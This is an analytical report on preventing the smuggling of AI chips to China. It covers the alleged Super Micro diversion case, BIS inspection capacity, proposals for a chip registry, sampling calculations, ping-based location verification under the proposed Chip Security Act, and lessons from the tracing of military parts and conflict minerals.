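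The defendants also allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Super Micro's auditors came in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly put serial number stickers on some of the same replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them. The U.S. Attorney's Office calls this an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether it deceived the officials.

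Like a tag moved to another bag of ore, the right sticker on a replica will match the list of serial numbers.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, as Freifeld (2026) reports in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Under a deal with prosecutors, he admitted four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. His plea does not establish what Liaw knew or how many servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court.

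Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive wrote that the men had deceived the company, and the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. If that is right, Super Micro's compliance team was trying to check a customer while one of the company's founders worked against the team.

Other cases are smaller. One, involving the company Hao Global, ended in a plea deal, and 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. In early October prosecutors charged a Californian with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. As of Constantin's account, he had not yet answered the charge in court.

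### What BIS can check today

BIS, which enforces the export controls, learns about diversion from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies that report themselves, and *end-use checks*. In an end-use check, such as the December 2025 inspection of Company-1, an official visits a buyer abroad to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as promised.

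BIS's officers carried out over 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, according to a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee. These checks covered all goods that BIS controls, not only chips. The bureau had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025. If it had the same number a year earlier, each did about 127 checks, or one every two working days, often in several countries. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, one officer covered Australia and all of South-East Asia, where Company-1 and Megaspeed operated.

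GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024. Much of the recent money went to controls on Russia and to a new office for the security of communications technology. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted one for the whole bureau in 2016.

The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, up from $235 million in fiscal 2026 (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad, which would bring the number abroad to nearly five times the 2025 level. Congress decides how much of this BIS gets. Even the full request is less than the value of the servers that prosecutors say went to China in those few weeks of 2025.

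BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, has argued that investigators already have more cases and leads than they can handle, according to Torres Trade Law. A registry would produce more leads, which would be of little use if nobody had time to pursue them. Lack of money may not be the only obstacle to enforcement. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee that penalties had been "anemic" before the current administration and that BIS was now doing its job better than ever. But former Commerce Department officials allege failures to act on evidence of chip smuggling under the same administration, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026).

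A rule of 16 November 2026 extends the licence requirement for AI chip sales to five more countries and tightens scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres abroad, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS will therefore examine more buyers before they receive chips, but it will still depend on tips, intelligence and visits to find out what they do afterwards.

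### What a registry would record

A chip registry would give BIS, or an international body, a list to check chips against. In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis proposed that Congress direct BIS to require registration when a chip is made and a report whenever it changes hands. Nvidia and AMD then had over 95 per cent of the market, so the government could have registered nearly all new chips by dealing with two or three companies.

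In the international registry that Sastry and colleagues describe, each chip would have a unique identifier, and producers, sellers and resellers would report all transfers. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes tracking for a more ambitious purpose, verifying that nobody is breaking rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine some of the snapshots. Shavit would also monitor the supply chain, because a developer could evade these inspections by collecting many untracked chips.

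A full record of a chip's life would need at least these entries:

| Event | Who would report it | How the entry could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | Someone leaves a chip off the list |
| Installation in a server | Server maker | Someone later moves the chip to another server |
| Sale | Seller and buyer | The buyer is a front for somebody else |
| Move to another site | Holder | The holder doesn't report it |
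| Scrapping | Holder | The chip still works and the holder sells it |

Companies would be more likely to report sales honestly if the last recorded holder had to account for the chip. In Britain, the registered keeper of a car may keep receiving its parking fines until the authorities hear about the sale, so sellers have a good reason to report it. Similarly, a distributor that sold 500 GPUs without telling the registry would have to explain at the next inspection where they were.

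The rule works less well when the last holder has little to lose. A smuggler can set up a company, register it as the buyer and abandon it once the chips are gone. The registry's record would be correct, but the company it named would have only an empty office. Requiring the buyer to confirm each sale would stop a seller from inventing a customer, but it wouldn't stop a real customer from acting as a front. To keep out fronts, the registry would have to refuse buyers who couldn't show that they had a data centre, but Company-1 allegedly had false leases to show that it did.

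In the Super Micro case, a list of owners would have added little by itself, because Super Micro already knew it had sold the servers to Company-1. A registry would be more useful for adding up a company's purchases from several sellers, which no single server maker can do. Megaspeed, for example, reportedly bought from both Nvidia and a server maker called Aivres. An official who saw all of a company's purchases could compare them with the electricity and floor space at its sites, much as ITSCI compares tags with what a mine could produce.

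Convergence Analysis also considered security features inside the chip to enforce registration, but thought them hard to implement and probably possible to bypass. Congress has since taken more interest in such features. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way to verify their location. CSET favours doing this with timing signals between the chip and trusted servers.

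### Resellers abroad, and the privacy objection

The United States can easily make Nvidia register its chips, but it would find it harder to make a reseller in Malaysia report a sale to a data centre in Thailand when neither company is American. The United States already claims some authority over such companies, because it requires a foreign owner to get a licence before re-exporting a controlled chip to China. A registry would also require them to report lawful sales that need no such licence, and Convergence Analysis found no American precedent for requiring reports of sales between two foreign organisations.

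It suggested expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets the United States control some foreign-made goods because they depend on American technology. A company that refused to report could lose access to American supplies, including future chips. That threat is serious for a data-centre operator that will want the next generation of GPUs, but much less so for a company set up to handle a single shipment.

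Nvidia could also write the duty to report into its sales contracts and require each buyer to pass it on to the next. The Pentagon's clause on counterfeit parts works similarly, and some subcontractors resisted it. A foreign reseller that had never dealt with Nvidia might resist too.

Convergence Analysis expected American allies to object to worldwide reporting as an overreach of American power and surveillance. Their concern is understandable, since Washington would learn from the registry how much computing power each of their companies and public bodies had, and roughly when they were buying more. Convergence Analysis expected little harm to innovation because the registry would not restrict anyone by itself. But it also said a registry would make other policies easier, including limits on computing power, which some opponents would fear.

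A narrower registry could meet part of the objection. It could cover only data-centre chips, not the GPUs in games consoles, and record who holds each chip and at which site, but not what it is computing. Manufacturers could keep the detailed records and release them only when an inspector asked about a particular chip. A leak would then do less damage, but officials could no longer add up a company's purchases across sellers. Outsiders would also find it harder to check whether the system worked, as with the mineral schemes.

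### How many chips an inspector needs to see

An inspector doesn't have to see every chip in the registry. Suppose that it lists 100,000 chips and that 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent, have gone to China. The calculation is the same as for L-3's memory chips. If a share *f* is missing, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one missing chip is:

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The inspector needs 299 checks for a 95 per cent chance of detection when *f* is 1 per cent, because 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> must be no more than 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

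| Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The size of the registry hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The same 299 checks would be enough for 10 million chips, although 1 per cent would then be 100,000 missing chips, a large number to overlook.

Random checks should find large diversions easily. If Megaspeed really was missing 50,000 of 136,000 GPUs, or 37 per cent, an inspector who asked to see seven chosen at random from the full 136,000 would have had about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one missing GPU.

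The formula works only if the inspector samples from a complete list, because an unregistered chip can't be drawn. The inspector must also choose the chips, and the holder must not have time to bring in others from elsewhere. If the holder chooses, the result is unreliable, as it was when L-3's supplier sent 18 good chips for testing.

The checks must also be independent, which is expensive when the chips are spread across many countries. Suppose 100 companies have 1,000 chips each, and one company has sold its entire stock to a smuggler. Checking 299 chips drawn at random from the whole registry gives a 95 per cent chance of catching that company, but inspectors would have to visit about 95 companies. If they saved on travel by visiting ten companies at random and checking 30 chips at each, they would make 300 checks but have only a 10 per cent chance of catching it, because they would have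 to include it in the ten they visit.

A missing chip may also have an innocent explanation. If half a per cent of entries are wrong because of broken chips and late paperwork, 299 checks have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one such error, even if nobody has smuggled anything. BIS would need staff to investigate these cases.

Finally, inspectors have to be able to tell a real chip from a fake. If replicas fool them half the time, they need 598 checks instead of 299. If replicas fool them every time, no number of checks will help. An inspector who only read the stickers in Company-1's warehouse could have checked thousands of dummy servers without finding any chips missing, and would have learned more by switching on five of them.

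## Checking where an AI chip is after it has been sold

A working AI chip, unlike a bag of ore or a dummy server, can reply to a message sent over the internet. Several researchers have proposed using such replies to check remotely whether an exported chip is still in a permitted country. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some kind of location check. By early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law.

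### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill covers high-performance AI chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Category 4A090 is for computers that contain such chips. In Cotton's version, each product would need a "chip security mechanism" before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that somebody had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without permission.

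Bill Huizenga, the congressman who also wants to end the conflict minerals rule, sponsors the House version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a mechanism on every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", as far as is practicable with the techniques available when the act becomes law.

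The quoted text lets Commerce choose the mechanism, which can be software, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a company might know when to expect the auditors and could move incriminating equipment before they arrived. Commerce could prevent this by requiring audits at short notice, but the quoted text doesn't require it to.

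The bill also doesn't require a *kill switch*, a way to disable a chip remotely, according to the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that supports the bill. Under the committee's wording, a chip already in a foreign data centre would need a mechanism only if someone re-exported or transferred it. The bill would not cover most of the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already taken to China.

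Supporters want to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one has a good chance of becoming law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by October. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach them, and only Scott's approval was still needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

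The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December. Negotiators still had to release the final text of the defence bill, both houses had to vote on it and the president had to sign it. The final wording may differ from the committee's.

### How a ping check works

The method that gets the most attention is *ping-based location verification*, also called delay-based verification. A ping is a short message that measures how long a reply takes to come back. The check goes like this:

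1. Before the sale, the manufacturer puts a unique secret key in the chip and records how to recognise that key's signature.
2. After the sale, a trusted server at a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
5. Other landmarks do the same, and the verifier combines the results.

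The challenge and the signed reply identify the chip, as with DARPA's dielet. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

maximum distance = (round-trip time × signal speed) ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. The distance is divided by two because the signal travels out and back. But a signal can travel faster through air than through glass, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

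| Round-trip time | Maximum distance in fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore, about 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland, even if its owner has the fastest connection that physics allows. The verifier doesn't learn whether the chip is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, but that may not matter for export controls.

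A smuggler could leave a computer in Kuala Lumpur to receive the challenge and forward it to the real chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. The round trip would add at least 25 milliseconds in fibre, or about 17 at the speed of light in a vacuum, and the landmark would detect the delay. The smuggler could avoid this delay only by having the computer in Kuala Lumpur sign the reply itself, which would require the chip's key.

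### Why real networks give looser answers

Cables don't run in straight lines, routers delay messages, and the chip takes time to sign. If delays and signing took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for only 6, and the chip is at most 600 km away in fibre. But the landmark measures only the total, so it has to allow for 1,000 km or more. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km.

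This works well enough in Singapore but much less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply in under a millisecond to show that the chip was not in China. An honest owner with a slow connection would fail that test. More landmarks, closer to the data centres, would help.

According to IAPS, showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country is easier than finding an unknown chip anywhere in the world, which is a hard problem with several parts still unsolved. IAPS thought the easier check was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

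A smuggler could try to cheat a location check in three ways. The first is to slow the chip's reply down, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. This can hide where the chip is, but it can't prove that the chip is where the owner claims, for example in Singapore. Speeding the reply up is more useful to a smuggler. Messages travel faster than usual on *dark fibre*, spare cable that carries no other traffic, so a verifier that guesses locations from typical internet delays could place the chip too close. The maximum distance calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum would still hold. The third way is to take over a landmark, a server at a known location that times the replies, and invent the times.

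Ping checks don't work while a chip is switched off, so they can't locate chips during shipping and storage, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The servers that Company-1 allegedly sent on to China might never have answered a ping from where they were supposed to be. American officials have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But a tracker hidden in the packaging no longer follows the goods once somebody repacks them.

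A smuggled chip may also never reply, because its new owner can keep it off the public internet. The landmark can't distinguish it from a chip that is broken, in a warehouse or in a secure facility with no outside connection. If 2 per cent of 500,000 exported chips didn't reply, somebody would have to account for 10,000 chips. The verifier therefore needs a list of the chips that ought to reply and a rule about what happens to owners whose chips don't. IAPS mentions one possible rule, which is to lock or slow down a chip until its location has been verified. A smuggled chip kept offline would then be slowed or unusable, but the rule would also be a kill switch, which the bill's supporters say the bill doesn't contain.

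### How CSET and IAPS compare the methods

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of location verification. They looked at five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS and ping checks. Feldgoise told Tavenner that an effective method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

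GPS can locate a chip far more precisely than a ping can, to within 3 to 100 metres according to IAPS. But the chip works out its own position from satellite signals and reports it, and someone can fake those signals with equipment costing about $200. The signals may also not reach chips inside a data centre.

Avellar and Grunewald, whose paper IAPS also published, rated ten methods that the government or companies could introduce within about a year. Their ratings mostly agree with CSET's, with one exception.

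| Method | Meets all four CSET criteria | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes | High |
| Ping check | Yes | High |
| Mail-in inspection | No | High |
| Video inspection | No | Medium |

In a mail-in inspection, BIS picks a chip by its serial number and tells the owner to send it to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. BIS checks the chip and sends it back. Avellar and Grunewald argue that these inspections would disrupt owners very little, because data centres already replace faulty GPUs. In one group of 1,056 GPUs, technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. BIS could begin in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

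Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn that an owner could send a different chip with the right serial number on it. The deadline is also loose enough that a smuggler who still had access to the requested chip might bring it back in time, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. That would become impractical if BIS asked for many chips. CSET's caution about security still seems justified, at least until embassy staff can switch the chip on and check its key.

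Video is cheaper than a visit, but the owner could use AI to fake footage of a full server room. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor give unexpected instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Inspectors can also be deceived in person. Avellar and Grunewald note that during one inspection in the Super Micro case, a defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm, and they advise inspectors to check who is showing them round.

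CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what physical inspections and ping checks would each cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks. This is a strong result, though each scenario is a combination of assumptions rather than a separate piece of evidence. It is also unsurprising, since a server can ping every chip every day and an inspector has to travel. Feldgoise said that ping checks still have "serious limitations" and that inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up leads. He called the amount of smuggling they would deter "unknowable".

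Avellar and Grunewald similarly recommend continuous ping checks, occasional video checks, and inspections of high-risk buyers and places where something looked wrong. They also point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency's past focus on particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A chip inspector who visits only the addresses on a list could similarly miss chips kept elsewhere.

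The two IAPS publications give quite different costs. The 2024 report estimated that a ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The 2026 paper gives up to $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. That comes to about $13 million to $63 million over five years. The 2026 paper cites the 2024 report for these figures, so the higher estimate doesn't seem to come from new research.

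Even the higher figure, $12.5 million, is small for this industry. At 2023 prices of $10,000 to $40,000 per chip, it would buy about 300 to 1,250 chips. But these estimates leave out the cost of staff to investigate 10,000 chips that don't respond, which would probably be higher than the cost of the servers.

Sources agree less about how soon ping checks would be possible. Avellar and Grunewald count them among the methods possible in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two to four years, though for a more demanding purpose, and describes the precision as relatively low.

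### If someone takes the key out of the chip

A ping check relies on a key to tie the chip to its record. Someone who copied the key from a chip could put the copy in another computer, leave that computer in Kuala Lumpur and send the chip to China. The decoy would sign every challenge correctly and reply on time. The registry would still list the chip at its registered address, and nobody would notice the swap until an inspector visited.

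Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, take this threat seriously because Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory. But each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 5,000 chips would have to attack each one separately and might ruin some of them. That is probably too much work for a broker, though a government with good laboratories might manage it.

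Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its physical quirks instead, since no two GPUs leave the factory exactly alike. Their program makes a GPU's processing units race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter, and records the order in which they get there as a fingerprint. This order differs slightly from chip to chip. A number called a *seed* changes the details of the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Without a seed, the owner could record the fingerprint once, send the chip to China and keep replaying the recording.

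Before the sale, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store the fingerprint each one produces. After the sale, the landmark would send the chip one of these seeds, compare the reply with the stored fingerprint and measure how long the reply took.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs that they rented from a cloud provider. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They treated eight of each ten runs as the manufacturer's records and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. A single run matched correctly 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, every match was correct.

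Twenty-four GPUs are very few compared with the hundreds of thousands in use, and a larger group would contain more chips that resemble each other. The margin of error on the perfect score goes down to 98.5 per cent. If 1.5 per cent of checks on 100,000 legitimate chips failed, each round would produce 1,500 false alarms. Tee and Happel also don't yet know whether a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, is moved or runs at a different temperature.

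Timing may be a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, but only a few milliseconds of signal travel time separate Singapore from China. If a smuggler made the program run 1 per cent faster, the chip would reply 29 milliseconds early, which is enough time for a signal to travel 2,900 km through fibre and back. Tee and Happel recognise this risk and say that people would need to try repeatedly to break the method before anyone relied on it.

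The manufacturer would also need a lot of records, because each seed should be used only once. One check a week for five years would require 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, each chip would need about an hour and 40 minutes of testing. This would be affordable for a $30,000 product, but the testing has to happen before the chip leaves the factory, or at least while someone trustworthy still has it.

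### What the industry objects to

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which had opposed the Pentagon's DNA marking in 2012, came out against the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member of SIA. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

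Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. He wants the bill to pass, so his word alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia's own products support his account. Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic ping check has already worked on H100s, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a version that uses signal delays to its own servers, starting with its newer Blackwell chips. SIA could still be right about other companies, and right that nobody has tested such a system against determined smugglers.

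Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software, in December 2025. Customers can use it to follow the performance of their chips across several data centres, and it can indicate which country a chip is in. It was optional at first, which made it of little use against smuggling, because a smuggler would not install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require its *neocloud* customers outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Faisal writes that the software can track chips for American government audits.

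This would help with a company like Megaspeed, if Nvidia enforces it. It would help less with a buyer that orders servers through a reseller and says they are for its own use. Nvidia would also be collecting evidence against its own customers, so BIS would want to see the measurements as well as Nvidia's conclusions.

A second group of objections concerns trust. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their own location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The accusation was poorly supported, but it shows how a rival could use location checks to put customers off American chips. CSIS also asks whether such measures would preserve trust in American technology.

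The Center for AI Safety replies that a ping check would reveal only a chip's approximate region, and nothing about the model it is training or the data it is processing. Companies such as Nvidia already collect more sensitive information about how their customers' chips are running. This is a good answer about the check itself, where the low precision of pings is an advantage, but it is less convincing about what might come later. A customer in Jakarta may accept that today's firmware sends only a signature and still worry about the next update, particularly because Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the system would verify that licence before the chip could connect. Independent experts could inspect the firmware, but they would have to do so again after each update.

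Supporters also argue that location checks would let American companies sell more. If BIS could see where chips were, it could approve exports to countries it now has to treat with suspicion. The Center for AI Safety expects that fewer companies in those countries would then turn to Chinese chips. IAPS made a similar argument in 2024. But BIS would first have to relax some licences, and nothing in the committee text that Rehman quotes requires it to.

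Nvidia has also objected that location checks aren't foolproof. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware, but says such hardware would need a lot more research. In the meantime, a large smuggling operation would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is persuasive because a few stray chips don't matter much. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after their first export. An imperfect check would improve on that, provided officials don't treat a passed check as proof that nothing is wrong.

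### A chip in Malaysia with a user in China

A ping check can correctly locate a chip and still miss the user the rules are meant to stop, because the landmark gets the same reply whoever is using the chip. If a Malaysian data centre rents 10,000 GPUs to a Chinese company over the internet, all of them will reply from Malaysia, on time and with the right signatures. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this point about Singapore, where a GPU might be serving an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

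American rules generally allow such rentals, so in most cases a ping would have nothing illegal to detect. That may change under another of the three bills that Scott approved, the AI Overwatch Act, which according to Faisal includes language aimed at Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.

To enforce such a rule, BIS would need information from the cloud provider. Avellar and Grunewald suggest audits of how much computing power a provider supplies to each customer, and checks on whether the customer's declared use fits its line of business. They rate the audits as moderately effective and the business checks as weak. Both depend on the provider's records and on knowing who is behind a customer. A Chinese company could rent through a front, just as Company-1 allegedly bought servers for others. Renting would also become more attractive as location checks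 made smuggling harder, because the customer gets the computing power without moving a chip.

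## Which lessons carry over to AI chips

Researchers who want to track AI chips have looked for older systems to learn from. *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists five traits of a good analogy: the tracked item is a physical object, it is economically important, it has both civilian and military uses, its owners have to register what they hold and every transfer, and they face penalties if they don't. An ideal analogy would have many of these traits, but not necessarily all.

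Military parts and conflict minerals are economically important physical goods with both civilian and military uses. Counterfeiters sell commercial chips as military ones, and American defence purchasing rules restrict where tantalum and tungsten can come from, according to the OECD's *Enhancing Resilience Through Traceability*.

Both precedents do worse on registration. Defence contractors keep their own purchase records, and nobody has a list of who owns which memory chip. ITSCI's logbooks do record transfers, but only as far as the smelter. Few of the penalties concern registration either. An American who knowingly sells counterfeits to the military can go to prison, but can't be punished for failing to register the sale, because there is no register. A company can be penalised for a false filing on conflict minerals, but Moreau-Kastler (2026), in *No Blood in my Mobile*, points out that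 the law has no direct penalty for buying the minerals. It relies on campaigners to shame the buyers.

The forum post's examples include cars, firearms and real estate, and some of these fit the list better. But the list leaves out a trait that matters a lot for AI chips, which is that somebody can make money by falsifying the record. A homeowner, by contrast, wants the land register to be right because it protects their claim to the house. Military parts and conflict minerals have the missing trait, so they are useful for learning how tracking fails, even if a car register is a better model for the paperwork.

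### How the three cases compare

In the table, the minerals column describes tagged coltan from Rwanda. The AI chip column describes a registry that nobody has built yet.

| | Military electronic parts | Tagged coltan | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Many chip makers, some of which no longer make the part | Many small mines | Two designers with over 95% of the market in 2024 |
| Units | Total unknown; about a million suspect parts reported over two years | About 41,000 bags of 50 kg in 2025 | Millions a year |
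| Value per unit | Cents to thousands of dollars | About $2,700 a bag at a 30% grade | $10,000 to $40,000 in 2023 |
| Identity at origin | Printed markings that a counterfeiter can sand off | None until an official adds a tag | Serial number and secret key |
| Direction of tracing | Backward to the manufacturer | Backward to the mine | Forward to the current holder |
| Who keeps the record | Each contractor; GIDEP for suspect parts | State officials and ITSCI | BIS or the chip makers, under most proposals |
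| Does the holder want the truth known? | Usually, until a report would cause trouble | Not if the ore is smuggled | Not if the chip is smuggled |
| Penalty for a breach | Up to 20 years in prison for knowingly selling dangerous fakes; repair costs for some contractors | Suspension from ITSCI | Fines or prison for illegal exports |

The table shows several advantages that chips have over ore, and a working chip can also answer a challenge. It is hard to avoid the system by making chips in secret, too. A workshop in Shantou can produce a fake military part with acid and a laser, but Sastry and colleagues argue that it would be very difficult to build a factory for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. (China does make AI chips of its own, which an American registry would not include.)

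On the other hand, chips are easy to carry and companies make millions of them a year, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes. The bigger difficulty is that smuggling has no victim who will complain. The Navy doesn't want fake transistors in its helicopters, so it will help an investigator who finds some. When a broker sells smuggled GPUs to a Chinese company, both sides get what they wanted, and both want to hide the sale. The same is true of a trader and an exporter who put a Rwandan tag on coltan from Rubaya. So although AI chips are physically similar to military parts, the people who trade them have incentives closer to those of coltan traders.

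### The factory's entry and the entries after it

The IEA and OECD write that tracing systems "can only be as reliable as the data they receive". In both cases, people attached genuine tags to the wrong goods at the start. Traders said coltan from Rubaya got its tags in Kigali, and testing companies could put authentic plant DNA on chips whose history they didn't know.

The factory's entry is unlikely to be the main problem for AI chips, because Nvidia has no obvious reason to register a chip under a false number and a secret key is hard to move to another chip.

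Later entries, in which sellers and buyers report who has the chip and what it is for, are weaker. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates rely on buyers to declare how they will use controlled goods, and that people planning to divert the goods won't admit it. In the Super Micro case, the servers were genuine, but the buyer's stated purpose was allegedly false from the first sale.

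Manufacturers should still register each chip and its key before it leaves the factory, so that investigators have a reliable record to check later claims against. They should also hire outside laboratories to try to extract the keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls protecting the key the main security issue for remote location checks.

Chips already in use need a different first entry. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimated that companies had exported about a million controlled chips by October 2023. Their owners would have to declare them, but an owner with smuggled chips would stay silent. BIS could compare the declarations with the manufacturers' shipping records and look first for undeclared chips.

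### Who checks the chips, and who pays the checker

An auditor who only reads documents repeats any errors in them, as RMI's auditors may have done with Rwandan coltan. An experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, showed that auditors can also add errors of their own.

The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as breaking the limit for particulate matter, when 59 per cent were. The trial covered 473 plants, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. For 233 of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent agencies recheck some of their work. In the second year, they added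 a bonus for accuracy. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, but the trial changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

Document checks are still worth doing, because they are cheap and catch careless companies. Avellar and Grunewald rate the checks' effectiveness as low but think they can work against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. Physical checks can also fail, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case show. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest screening the equipment by serial number, then switching on a chip and checking its key.

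The inspector should choose the chips at random. CNAS calculated that checking one chip in 2,000 each year would give BIS a 90 per cent chance of noticing if smugglers had taken 10,000 or more within six months. Epoch AI estimates that many times more were smuggled in 2025, so checks on this scale should easily have revealed a problem, provided the chips were in the registry.

BIS may not have enough staff for this. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, proposes that importers hire private auditors. BIS would accredit the auditors and could punish them for failing to carry out their plans. If auditors visited larger sites more often, about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months.

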